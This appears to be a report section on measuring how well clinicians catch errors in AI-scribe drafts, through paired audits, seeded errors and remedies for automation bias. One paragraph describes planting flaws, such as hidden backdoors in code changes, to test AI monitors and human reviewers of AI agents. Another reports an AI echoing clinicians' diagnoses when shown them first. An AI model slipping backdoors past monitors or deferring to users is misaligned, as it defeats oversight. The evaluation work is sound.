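Wrong output was far more common in most of these experiments than dangerous errors are in practice. It appeared in 22% of the drafts in the inbox study, 30% of the later mammograms and half of the cases in Pakistan. In Taylor's pilot, 5.3% of AI scribe drafts had a serious error, and Mass General Brigham reported that 7% of messages drafted by GPT-4 would have been unsafe without editing.

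The gap between planted and real error rates is smaller when errors of every severity are counted. *One note in three* (2026) examined 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes and found a verified failure in 24.8% of them. That figure excludes invented identities and dates, because a connected patient record would normally supply those details. But the share of sampled notes that failed ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard the researchers applied. A planted-error rate of 22% may therefore be realistic for errors in general but far too high for potentially fatal ones.

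Frequent errors in experiments probably make reviewers seem better at catching them than they would be at work, where long runs of sound drafts can lead to learned carelessness. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, three wrong figures in a row didn't make participants more careful, which is some evidence against this. But it is weak evidence about how months of good drafts affect a person's attention.

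Other differences could make reviewers catch fewer errors in experiments than they would at work. The cases are invented, nobody gets hurt, and the participants never met the patient. The hospital's clinician spoke to her patient and may remember that he had stopped his blood thinner. She would also have to answer for the mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, and all three differ between an online experiment and a clinic.

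Several studies tested models that have since been overtaken, and in some of them people wrote the errors. Better models make fewer mistakes. Chanda and colleagues found that GPT-5 with the same retrieval system answered 93.0% of a larger set of questions correctly. Its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, because the obvious ones will have disappeared first. If so, detection rates from older models overstate how often reviewers would catch a newer model's errors, though none of these experiments tested the same reviewers on errors that an old and a new model actually made.

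### A plausible detection rate

The main results are as follows. "Caught" means that the person corrected the error or gave the right answer despite wrong advice.

| What people checked | Share of items with wrong AI output | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatology answers, when the physician was right beforehand | 12.5% | 65% |
| Dermatology answers, all physicians | 12.5% | 34% |
| Diagnoses of written cases | 50% | 54–62%, inferred from averages |
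| Emissions figures | 57% | 31–82%, by type of error |
| Drafted replies to patients | 22% | 25–35% |
| Mammogram ratings | 30% | 20–46%, by experience |

Averaging these figures would make little sense because the tasks are so different, but most fall between about a quarter and two thirds. The undergraduates Skitka studied in the 1990s resisted about 35% of their flight simulator's wrong instructions, which is in the same range.

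Until it has its own figure, the hospital could reasonably plan for clinicians to catch between 30% and 65% of serious errors in its notes. The lower end suits errors that take some thought to recognise, or notes that a clinician signs hours after the visit, and the upper end suits errors that contradict something she clearly remembers. She might exceed 65% for wrong doses that she reads minutes after discussing them, but none of these experiments tested clinicians on notes of their own consultations.

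At those detection rates, if 5% of the hospital's 10,000 monthly drafts contained a serious error, between 175 and 350 of the 500 errors would enter the record. If clinicians caught 90%, as the previous section optimistically assumed, only 50 would. Based on the speech recognition figure, a 90% catch rate may be possible, but a hospital that claims it for AI-drafted notes would need its own evidence.

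If the hospital's clinicians caught errors in this range, 30% to 65%, they would correct 150 to 325 drafts a month. The other 875 to 1,050 drafts counted in the hospital's 12% edit rate would either have had no serious error before the edit or still have one after it.

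## How to test whether reviewers catch errors at work

The 30% to 65% range comes from experiments on other people doing other tasks. To get its own figure, the hospital needs to know which drafts were wrong. Experts can check a sample of real drafts, or the hospital can insert errors into drafts itself. The European standard isn't final yet, so the hospital has to design these tests without an official template.

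### Paired audit

In a paired audit, independent experts judge a random sample of drafts and the signed notes that clinicians made from them, without knowing which version they are reading. Suppose they find a serious error in 5% of the drafts, and 3.5% of the signed notes still contain an error from the draft. The clinicians have then caught 30% of the errors:

H = 1 − r/p = 1 − 3.5%/5% = 30%

The speech recognition figures in the previous section came from a similar audit. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 dictated notes from two American health care organisations. A student replayed each recording to establish what the doctor had said. Annotators then looked for errors in the software's text, a professional transcriptionist's edited version, and the note the doctor signed.

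The transcriptionists cut the number of notes with a clinically significant error from 138 to 32. The doctors, who are the closest match for the hospital's clinicians, then cut it to 17, a reduction of a little under half. Sixteen signed notes still had the question marks that transcriptionists type in place of words they can't make out, which suggests that some doctors didn't read the notes closely before signing them.

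The researchers don't report hiding from the annotators which version they were reading. The hospital should hide this, because an expert who knows that a colleague has already checked a note may expect fewer errors and find fewer. A program can draw the sample, including notes that clinicians signed unchanged, and remove signatures and timestamps. One expert gets the draft and another gets the signed note, each with the recording. If the clinician signed the draft unchanged, one expert's judgement should count for both versions, because two experts who disagree about the same text could make it look as if the clinician had corrected an error.

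The experts also need a written standard that stays the same from month to month. *One note in three* reports that an AI reviewer confirmed 9.3% of suspected errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one, with the same model and evidence. Human experts' judgments may not shift that much, but a hospital that changed its instructions between two audits couldn't compare the results.

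Experts also miss errors. In the dictation study, each annotator overlooked about a fifth of the errors the other marked. If experts miss the same share in both versions, p and r shrink together and H stays at 30%. But errors that got past a clinician are probably harder to spot, so experts may miss a larger share in the signed notes, which would make the clinicians look better than they are. False alarms make clinicians look worse. If experts wrongly report a serious error in 2% of sound texts, p appears to be 6.9% and r 5.4%, and H drops to 21%. A second expert should confirm each reported error before anyone counts it.

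Someone then has to match the errors in each draft with those in its signed note, because clinicians also add errors of their own. Suppose 23 drafts in the sample have a serious error, and clinicians correct seven of them but introduce a new serious error into five other notes. There are now 21 signed notes with a serious error. Comparing only the totals gives H = 1 − 21/23, or 9%, even though the clinicians caught seven of the 23 errors, or 30%. The hospital should report the added errors separately, since patients are exposed to both kinds.

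How many drafts the experts need to check depends on how precise an answer the hospital wants. To estimate a share p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, it needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

If 5% of drafts contain a serious error (p = 5%), estimating that share to within two percentage points takes 457 drafts. An expert who needs ten minutes to check one version against the recording would need about 152 hours to check both the AI draft and the clinician's final version of each. The sample would contain only about 23 drafts with a serious error. If clinicians corrected seven of them, the true detection rate, H, could be anywhere from about 16% to 51%. Estimating H to within ten percentage points would take around 1,600 drafts.

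AI checkers could do part of this work. *One note in three* cites a benchmark in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries. But according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, such checkers often overlook omissions, so a person would still have to check whether a symptom such as chest pain was left out.

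An audit of real notes will also find errors that could still hurt someone. Among 457 signed notes, about 16 would have a serious error left over from the draft. The experts should review each note within days of the visit and report any errors immediately, so that the clinician can correct the record.

### Seeded errors

The most dangerous errors may be too rare to audit. If one kind occurs in 0.5% of drafts, a sample of 457 would contain about two examples. The hospital can instead put known mistakes, called seeded errors, into test drafts to see whether clinicians catch them.

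AI companies have the same problem with the people who review AI agents' work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and measuring the share that both AI monitors and people miss. It reports that, as of November 2026, nobody had publicly shared such a test of the human reviewers.

The test should use errors like those scribes make. In *One note in three*, failures clustered in allergy and medication information, and two of the three products also recorded nonexistent physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* offers a way to collect more examples. Its researchers turned recordings of 11 real visits into anonymous scripts, had medical residents and researchers act them out in front of two commercial scribes, and sorted the errors into omissions, additions,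 wrong output, and irrelevant or misplaced text. The hospital could do the same with its own scribe and reuse the mistakes in its test.

Before the test, physicians who didn't write the errors should grade how severe each one is, perhaps on the 0-to-5 harm scale from Taylor's pilot. For *RadMatch* (2026), researchers wrote errors they intended to be clinically significant into radiology reports, but radiologists who hadn't seen the plan judged 71% of the invented findings to be insignificant. A hospital that skips this step might conclude that its clinicians miss dangerous errors when they sensibly ignored trivial ones.

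The hospital also has to decide beforehand what counts as a catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. Yet they revised their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases without one, so a log of their revisions would barely have distinguished cases with errors from those without. A catch should mean that the signed note has the right dose. The testers can ask afterwards whether a clinician who left the error in had noticed it. They should also include some correct drafts, because otherwise a clinician who changes everything will get a perfect score.

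The formula for the audit also works here. If clinicians catch about 70% of seeded errors, the hospital needs to seed about 81 to estimate that rate to within ten points. Even if clinicians catch all 30 errors in a smaller test, their miss rate could still be about 10%, because clinicians who miss 10% of such errors have about a 4% chance of catching all 30.

Both figures assume that the cases are independent, which they aren't if the same people review many of them. A clinician who misses one wrong dose is more likely to miss the next, so the hospital learns less from her ninth case than from her first. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per clinician and ρ (rho) measures how alike one clinician's results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

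Suppose nine clinicians review nine cases each, and the correlation between results from the same clinician (ρ) is 0.2. Their 81 reviews give about as much information as 31 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 10 points to 16. Having 81 clinicians review one case each avoids this problem. The cases should vary too, because if all 81 clinicians review the same wrong dose, the results mostly show how hard that one dose is to spot.

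### Planted threats at airports

Airports already test screeners by planting fake threats in their live work. A system called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener should report it, and the system then displays a message that the threat was fictitious. Airports judge a screener's performance by her hit rate, the share of these threats she finds (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). If her hit rate is too low, EU rules at many airports require her to retrain and pass a test before she goes back to work.

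Screeners at the European airport in the study had an average hit rate of 88%. That is far higher than most detection rates in the AI experiments, but screeners do little besides look for threats, and they know the system is testing them.

The pictures don't always look real. When 51 screeners rated 600 of them, they found that about 34% showed a badly placed threat or an unlikely scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners may therefore learn to spot fakes instead of threats. In the hospital, a reviewer could recognize a seeded sentence by a phrase the scribe never uses, which is another reason to reuse the scribe's own mistakes.

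In 2016, the US Government Accountability Office reported that some American airports had not sent complete results to the national database, so the agency in charge could make only limited use of them to improve training. Someone at the hospital has to be responsible for recording every planted error, including those that a clinician never reviewed.

### Why frequent testing can flatter reviewers

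People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment that first measured it. When the researchers cut the share of pictures containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. Later studies found the same effect in radiologists and airport screeners.

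*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell a target from its surroundings didn't change reliably. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true average shift may be smaller. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses to drifting attention. Both explanations seem plausible for a clinician reviewing her fortieth note of the day, but all of this research is about searching pictures, and nobody has shown that the effect is equally strong for text.

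A test with many seeded errors can therefore overstate the share of errors reviewers catch at work. A clinician could be more willing to act on a suspected error when half the drafts are wrong than in an ordinary week, when few are. In the earlier signal detection example, that difference in willingness alone raised the detection rate from 50% to 84%.

Planted targets can also change how well people find the real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. Scattering 50 extra displays, each with a T that the researchers pointed out afterwards, among 250 ordinary ones helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. But when there were two kinds of target, they improved mainly at finding the kind that the researchers planted most often.

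If the hospital planted only wrong doses, its clinicians might get better at noticing wrong doses but no better at noticing that the chest pain is missing from a note. Their test scores would then rise faster than the quality of their notes. They might also start changing things that were right. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that an earlier method, which used bursts of frequent targets, increased false alarms as well as detection, although Becker and colleagues saw no such increase.

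In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, feedback after every display made the low-prevalence effect stronger, probably because most of it confirmed that no target was present. But feedback helped when Becker and colleagues gave it only on planted targets. The hospital should therefore tell a clinician whether she caught a seeded error, but not give her feedback on every sound note.

The organization running the test should decide whether it wants to measure vigilance or improve it. Measuring vigilance in ordinary work requires planting errors rarely. Planting them often may make clinicians more careful, but the results then describe only clinicians who are tested often.

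### Protecting patients and staff

A wrong dose planted in a real patient's note could harm the patient, so the safest place for seeded errors is a separate test system. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* recommends one for trying out AI tools that handle patients' messages, because connecting them early to a live health record can endanger data and patients. In a test system, though, clinicians know they are being tested and have no memory of the patient to draw on.

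The alternative is to plant the error in live work and guarantee that the software intercepts it before anyone uses it. This is feasible for a drafted reply to a patient, since the software can block the message when the clinician presses send. It is harder for notes, because the block would have to work on every device and after a crash, and nobody else could be allowed to see the draft in the meantime. The clinician might also believe a planted wrong dose and prescribe it before she signs the note. Blocking the note wouldn't prevent that, so the hospital shouldn't plant errors in the notes of real patients.

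Testers can use actors to avoid planting errors in real patients' records. An actor attends an ordinary appointment under an invented name, the AI scribe drafts a note, and a tester adds an error to it. The clinician receives the draft along with her others and remembers the visit as well as any other. The hospital keeps the invented patient's record away from the pharmacy and billing. The main drawback is that each visit takes up an appointment a real patient could have had.

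A paired audit requires real patients' recordings. Ethics boards allowed the dictation study without patients' consent, but the hospital can't assume its own rules permit this. It should establish the legal basis first and tell patients that staff may replay recordings to check quality.

Clinicians should know that seeded tests take place and who will see the results, but not when a test will come. Secret testing would probably damage their trust, and clinicians who feel trapped may start rewriting every draft to be safe. The tests can still work when clinicians know about them. Airport screeners know that some threats are planted, and Becker and colleagues report that screeners have said these make the job more engaging.

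The hospital should also promise not to rank individuals on a few cases. If a clinician catches eight of the 12 seeded errors she meets in a year, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 86%.

### A second reviewer, or a judgement before the AI's

A cheaper method is to have a second clinician check the same draft against the recording, without seeing the first clinician's changes. Suppose that in 500 notes the first clinician corrects 10 serious errors and the second corrects 12, with six errors on both lists. The first clinician caught six of the 12 errors that the second found, so her detection rate is about 50%. The estimated total is 10 × 12 ÷ 6 = 20 errors. The two clinicians found 16 between them, which leaves an estimated four that both missed.

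This calculation assumes that when one clinician misses an error, the other is no less likely than usual to catch it. But both will probably miss a false sentence that reads fluently, so more than four errors likely remain and 50% is likely too high. Reading the same draft may also lead both clinicians to make the same mistake.

The hospital can test how much the AI's draft sways reviewers by asking for their judgement before showing it to them. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Some saw the AI's suggestions from the start, while others had to record a provisional diagnosis first. Those who recorded a diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer. They rarely changed their diagnosis after seeing the AI's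 suggestions, and when they disagreed with the AI they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Asking for a judgement first therefore protects reviewers from the AI's mistakes, but it can also lead them to ignore correct suggestions.

Where the judgement is a number, researchers often calculate the "weight of advice":

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a nurse puts a patient's risk at 20%, the system's estimate is 60% and she settles on 40%, she has given the system's estimate a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the estimate, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites research in which people gave outside advice an average weight of about 0.3, and a study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk with AI in which the average was about 0.54. A weight of 0.5 may be quite reasonable if the system is good,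 so the measure shows how much the system influenced the reviewer, not whether the influence was harmful.

To find harm, the hospital has to look at cases in which the AI was wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The researchers found a rate of automation bias of about 7%, counting cases in which wrong advice overturned a correct estimate. Time pressure didn't make these cases more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Some experts would presumably have changed their answers after two weeks anyway, so a hospital that copies this design should add a comparison group that makes both estimates without AI.

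The clinician could record two or three key facts, such as which medicines she changed, before she sees the draft note. If she enters "stopped blood thinner" and the draft lists the drug as current, the software can show her the mismatch. At 30 seconds a note, this would take 83 hours a month for all 10,000 notes, but less than an hour for a sample of 100.

### A monthly programme for the hospital

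Suppose 100 clinicians share the 10,000 notes equally. The hospital could combine its edit logs with a paired audit and seeded tests:

| Part | Each month | Staff time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit logs | All 10,000 notes | A few hours | Edit rates by type of change, approvals too quick for reading, corrections after signing |
| Paired audit | 153 random pairs | About 51 expert hours | Draft error rate to within 2 points each quarter; detection rate to within about 10 points each year |
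| Seeded tests | 33 actor visits, 27 with a planted error | About 14 clinician hours, plus actors | Detection rate for planted errors to within about 10 points each quarter |

The hours are based on ten minutes for each version of a note in the audit and 25 minutes for each actor's visit and the review that follows. Writing the cases and having a second expert confirm errors would take extra time.

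Over a quarter, 81 clinicians would each see an actor whose draft had one planted error, and another 18 would see an actor whose draft had none. A clinician who recognises an actor therefore can't be sure that the draft is wrong. She also reviews about 300 real drafts that quarter, of which about 15 have a serious error, so one planted error hardly changes how often she sees errors. If the testers divide the planted errors equally among omissions, additions and wrong details, they will have 27 of each per quarter. With so few, they can estimate each detection rate only to within about 17 percentage points, so smaller differences between the three rates may be due to chance.

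*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI companies record, for each defect in AI-generated work, how severe it was and whether it was found during review, after review but before use, or later. The hospital can also keep this record. A wrong dose that a pharmacist notices a week after the signature would go into the last group.

Once the audit has measured the draft error rate, p, and the detection rate, H, the edit rate from the logs can be used to calculate F, the share of sound drafts that clinicians change. If the edit rate is 12%, p is 5% and H is 30%, then F is about 11%.

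The audit and the actors' visits together take about 65 hours of expert and clinician time a month, less than half of the 167 hours needed for a one-minute second look at every note. A small practice with 500 notes a month couldn't run these tests alone, because its drafts would contain only about 25 serious errors. It could share an audit with other practices that use the same scribe for similar patients, since the draft error rate depends largely on the software. It would still have to test its own clinicians, because the detection rate depends on them.

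## What to do with the results

After a few months of testing, the hospital will have estimates of its draft error rate, p, its detection rate, H, and the time that review takes. It can then change the software, the review task, the staffing, or what it uses the software for. Here are four hypothetical results for a month with 10,000 drafts:

| Result | Drafts with a serious error | Share caught | Errors missed | What to change first |
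|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low detection, many draft errors | 500 | 30% | 350 | The software, or its use |
| Low detection, few draft errors | 50 | 30% | 35 | The review task |
| High detection at high cost | 500 | 90% | 50 | The review task, then the use |
| Wide differences between clinicians | 500 | 50% on average | 250 | Often the staffing |

### Choosing what to change

When clinicians miss most of the errors in a large number of bad drafts, asking them to try harder is a poor first step. To halve the number of missed errors through review alone, they would have to raise their detection rate from 30% to 65%, the top of the range the hospital was planning for. The supplier could achieve the same result by halving the draft error rate, if clinicians kept catching 30% of errors. Better drafts might make them less careful, but even if they caught nothing, 250 errors would get through instead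 of 350. Better drafts are certain to help if the new draft error rate is below the old error rate after review.

Until the supplier fixes the software, the hospital can use it for fewer tasks. If most of the serious errors are in the medicine list, for example, clinicians can write that section themselves. According to the EDPS, the provider of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, assumed that oncologists would catch the system's mistakes. But many of them lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it, and some patients received delayed or potentially harmful treatment.

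With only 50 serious errors a month, telling clinicians to read more carefully would take a lot of their time for each error caught. An extra minute per note adds up to 167 hours a month, or nearly five hours per error even if it caught all 35 that clinicians now miss. It makes more sense to narrow the task, for example by having the clinician confirm allergies, doses and stopped medicines while a program compares the medicine list with the prescribing record. The hospital should also stop presenting the clinician's signature as its main safeguard, because the software already gets most notes right.

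Thorough review can take up all the time the tool saves. If clinicians catch 90% of errors but need three minutes a note, review takes 500 hours a month, and the tool may save no time. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, a meta-analysis by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), found no overall time saving across the three studies that measured it, though the estimate ranged from about four minutes faster to five minutes slower. To shorten review, the hospital could first remove work unrelated to errors, such as rewording drafts into a specialty's usual style. It should repeat the seeded test after any cut in review time. If checking a draft still takes a clinic longer than writing the note, the clinic should stop using the scribe.

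Better drafts are also less certain to help here. If the number of errors in the drafts falls from 500 to 250, but reviewers catch 70% of them instead of 90%, the number of missed errors rises from 50 to 75.

Differences between clinicians may be smaller than they look. Suppose 100 clinicians are each given 12 seeded errors, and each has a true detection rate of 50%. By chance, about two of them will catch two or fewer, and about two will catch ten or more. The hospital will learn more by comparing groups. If clinicians who sign their notes in the evening miss more errors than those who sign after each visit, the hospital should change the schedule. If one specialty does badly, its drafts may contain subtler errors, which is a problem for the supplier to fix.

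Some differences between people will remain. Laux and Ruschemeier mention testing people for susceptibility to bias before selecting them for a role. That could work for a dedicated review team, but the hospital can't replace the clinician who heard what the patient said. It could add a second reader for notes that involve dangerous drugs. Two people who each catch 30% of errors would together catch 51% if their misses were unrelated, and probably fewer in practice. The EDPS notes that the first judgement has less influence if the two readers don't see each other's decisions.

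### Which remedies help reviewers catch errors

The remedies with the best support make checking easy or alert the reviewer to a conflict. Asking reviewers for a judgement before showing them the AI's output has had mixed results, and in one trial it may only have slowed people down. There is little direct evidence for giving reviewers extra time or requiring them to give reasons, and the evidence on training is discouraging. Most of the trials used written cases or simple laboratory tasks, so the hospital should try any remedy in a few clinics before adopting it everywhere.

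**More time and a lower workload.** Some hospitals have to start by giving clinicians more time or less work, because their clinicians don't have time to read every note. In a comment reported by Hindi (2025), in *Green*, Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, similarly says that human overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases. Extra time makes a check possible but doesn't guarantee one. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, after statistical adjustment, slower participants missed fewer errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, less time pressure made mistakes smaller but no less frequent. Neither study tested a lighter caseload.

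Links from each statement to its source could make AI output easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefits, and verify it when that takes less effort than working it out. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defences against manipulative AI conversations, summarises the evidence from five studies with 731 participants as showing that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task alone.

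A link from "Continue lisinopril 40 mg" to the right ten seconds of the recording would meet that condition. Unlike the passages that misled physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study, the clip would need little interpretation, because the clinician would only have to hear whether someone said 10 or 40. But links wouldn't help with the omitted chest pain, because the draft has no sentence about it to link from. The software could highlight parts of the transcript it didn't use in the draft, but the hospital would have to test whether anyone looks at them.

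**Marks on uncertain passages.** The EDPS and Wang and colleagues recommend showing reviewers how uncertain the AI's output is. The reliability cues in Qazi and colleagues' trial support this. But clinicians may check unmarked passages less carefully. Suppose they catch 80% of the errors in marked passages but only 10% of the others. If the marks cover 60% of the errors, clinicians catch 52% overall. If the marks cover only 20%, they catch 24%, which is worse than the 30% they catch without marks. The hospital should therefore put some of its seeded errors in unmarked passages.

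Asking reviewers to make a judgement before they see the AI's output is what researchers call cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people in which three such designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. But people also relied less on correct answers, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* points out, and they did not do significantly better than people without AI. *AI Watchdog* cites a later study in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

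Clinicians didn't clearly benefit from judging first either. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians work through written cases with an AI system. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI first scored significantly higher, by 8.9%. Judging first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, which could also be chance, but the gap rose to a significant 92 seconds when the researchers excluded people who hadn't followed the instructions. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's analysis, though, and the AI scored 87% alone, so the trial mainly tested how well clinicians used good advice.

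In the same trial, when the AI received the clinician's three diagnoses before giving its own, its output included all three in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it worked independently. If the hospital asks clinicians to note key facts first, the software should write its draft without access to those notes and compare the two afterwards. Otherwise the draft may repeat the clinician's mistake.

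Many systems ask reviewers for a reason only when they reject the output, which makes accepting it easier. In a study by Beck and colleagues, participants rejected fewer wrong figures when rejection meant extra work. Asking for a reason either way would remove that imbalance, but a clinician who has to justify 100 notes a month will soon paste in "reviewed and agreed". There seems to be no good trial of this remedy.

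An experiment published in July 2026 suggests prompting reviewers only when their judgment conflicts with the AI's. In Liu and Wu's *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, 96 physicians diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and then decided whether to change their answers. Physicians told they bore full responsibility were right 59.6% of the time, almost the same as the control group's 59.2%. Physicians in a third group saw prompts about responsibility when their diagnosis differed from the AI's, and they were right 71.7% of the time.

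A stern notice that the clinician is responsible for every note may therefore achieve very little. The prompts look more promising, but each group had only 24 physicians. Higher accuracy also doesn't prove that the physicians caught more AI errors, because they could have improved by accepting good advice.

Twenty hours of training didn't protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial from wrong advice. The EDPS cites research in which direct exposure to a system's failures during training reduced automation bias, and it recommends teaching people how to respond to the most common failures. However, early exposure to errors didn't help the participants in Beck and colleagues' study. For the hospital, an hour spent finding the scribe's past mistakes would still probably be more useful than a lecture on psychology.

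Remedies can also widen the gap between reviewers. Gajos found that forcing designs were more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking, and according to *AI Watchdog*, the psychiatric designs failed particularly among people who don't. A hospital that looked only at the average result could miss the clinicians who didn't benefit.

### How monitoring goes wrong

Suppose the hospital tells clinicians to edit at least 15% of drafts, up from 12%. They would have to edit another 300 notes a month, and the quickest way is to change a few words in each. Counting only edits to the content makes this harder, but a clinician can always add a harmless detail, so the hospital could meet its target without catching any more wrong doses.

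Pressure can also discourage staff from reviewing or changing the output. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to find supposed overpayments, staff were meant to check debt notices before they went out. The EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. At some Polish job centres, local managers discouraged or forbade changes to the computer's profiles because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The override rates in those offices reflected the managers' pressure more than the quality of the profiles.

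Logs detailed enough to show a ten-second approval can also show when a clinician took a break or which patients slowed her down. If managers use these logs or individual scores in appraisals, clinicians have good reason to leave notes open longer, avoid reporting their own mistakes and resist the audit. The hospital could show each clinician her own results privately and give managers figures for whole clinics. It would still need to act on an individual case if a patient were in danger, and should tell staff beforehand when it would do so.

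The EDPS recommends looking for the causes of a missed error in the tools, procedures and workload before blaming the operator. If a clinician signs a note with the wrong dose, the hospital should ask how many notes she had to review that evening and how easily she could have checked the recording. This is fairer to her and more likely to prevent another mistake.

Pushing reviewers to intervene can also do harm. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers trying to satisfy the AI Act may design systems that encourage over-correction, for example by telling reviewers that the provider doubts an output is correct. The provider would look cautious, but the resulting mistakes would harm the deployer and the people affected by its decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the law may implicitly accept some human error of this kind in order to protect human autonomy.

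That drawback can be significant because most drafts are sound. At the hypothetical hospital, a ten-point rise in detection would catch another 50 serious errors a month. If the same pressure led clinicians to introduce a new serious error into just over 0.5% of the 9,500 sound drafts, that would add 50 errors and cancel the gain. The paired audit would reveal this because it separately counts the errors clinicians introduce.

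### Green's argument and the reply

So far, the hospital has assumed that better review is worth pursuing. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that the evidence suggests people can't provide the oversight those policies require.

Green also argues that oversight rules can legitimise a flawed system without making it any better. If officials believe that a person will catch a system's mistakes, they may approve a system they would otherwise have rejected. When it then harms someone, the agency and the supplier can blame the employee who signed off the decision. In Green's view, training and forcing designs don't solve this problem because their benefits are limited.

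Green would put the burden of proof on institutions. An agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all, and give evidence that any proposed human oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. If it can't, it should improve the system or stop using it. Laux and Ruschemeier describe testing each oversight scheme for automation bias as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that, given the cost, lawmakers or standards bodies will want to require it for every high-risk system.

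One reply is that imperfect review still prevents harm. Clinicians who catch only 30% of 500 serious errors each month keep 150 out of the record that would get through without review. Green's own sources partly support this reply, including research by De-Arteaga and colleagues at an American child welfare hotline, where staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistaken risk scores.

This reply is right about whether to keep the reviewers once the system is running, but Green also asks whether the hospital should run the system. To answer that, the hospital needs to know how often clinicians make serious errors when they write notes without AI. If 4.5% of those notes have serious errors, or 450 a month, the reviewed AI notes are better, with 350. If only 2% do, or 200 a month, the AI adds 150 errors a month even after review. Clinicians catch 150 of the AI's errors in both cases, so the hospital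 can't use that number to decide whether to run the system.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, adding AI advice didn't clearly help. The pathology experts switched to the AI's side of a key threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. Of those switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. A more accurate AI could easily have led to more corrections than new errors, so the comparison has to use the system the hospital plans to buy.

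The hospital could run the comparison by introducing the scribe in randomly chosen clinics a few months before the others. Experts would judge notes from both sets of clinics against recordings, using the same standard. They should report serious errors separately for different groups of patients, since the average can improve even while notes get worse for people whose accents the software handles badly. The hospital should also compare how clinicians spend their time, because reviewing notes leaves them less time for patients.

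Whether oversight legitimises a flawed system depends partly on what managers do with the errors reviewers find. If the scribe keeps getting doses wrong for six months and nobody presses the supplier to fix it because "the doctor checks everything", Green's criticism applies to that hospital, however many errors its doctors catch. If reviewers' reports lead to fixes and drafts contain fewer errors, review is doing more good than the detection rate alone reflects.

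It seems fair to make the institution prove its case, since it has the drafts, logs and recordings, and patients don't. But strictly banning use until it has done so would make some of the evidence impossible to collect. A hospital could start with a test system and actors, then run a small pilot with extra checks, and expand only if the results justify it.

### What to show an auditor

Logs that meet the AI Act's record-keeping rules wouldn't be enough to show that review works. A deployer should be able to hand an auditor a file containing:

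- **Definitions.** What counts as an edit, a serious error and a catch, which notes the figures cover, and how much of each note the reviewer must check. The file should also state how much the system may do without a person's approval, a document that AESIA recommends for deployers.
- **Logs.** The original drafts and signed notes, or a documented sample if privacy rules require deletion, with software versions, viewing times and later corrections. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could also examine what reviewers were told about automation bias.
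- **Test results with their uncertainty.** The draft error rate, detection rate, residual error rate and number of errors that reviewers introduced, each with its sample size and margin of error. Results from seeded tests should be separate from those on real notes, and the file should include failed tests.
- **Actions taken.** What the hospital changed after each result, who decided, and whether a repeat test showed an improvement. If it chose to do nothing, the file should explain why.
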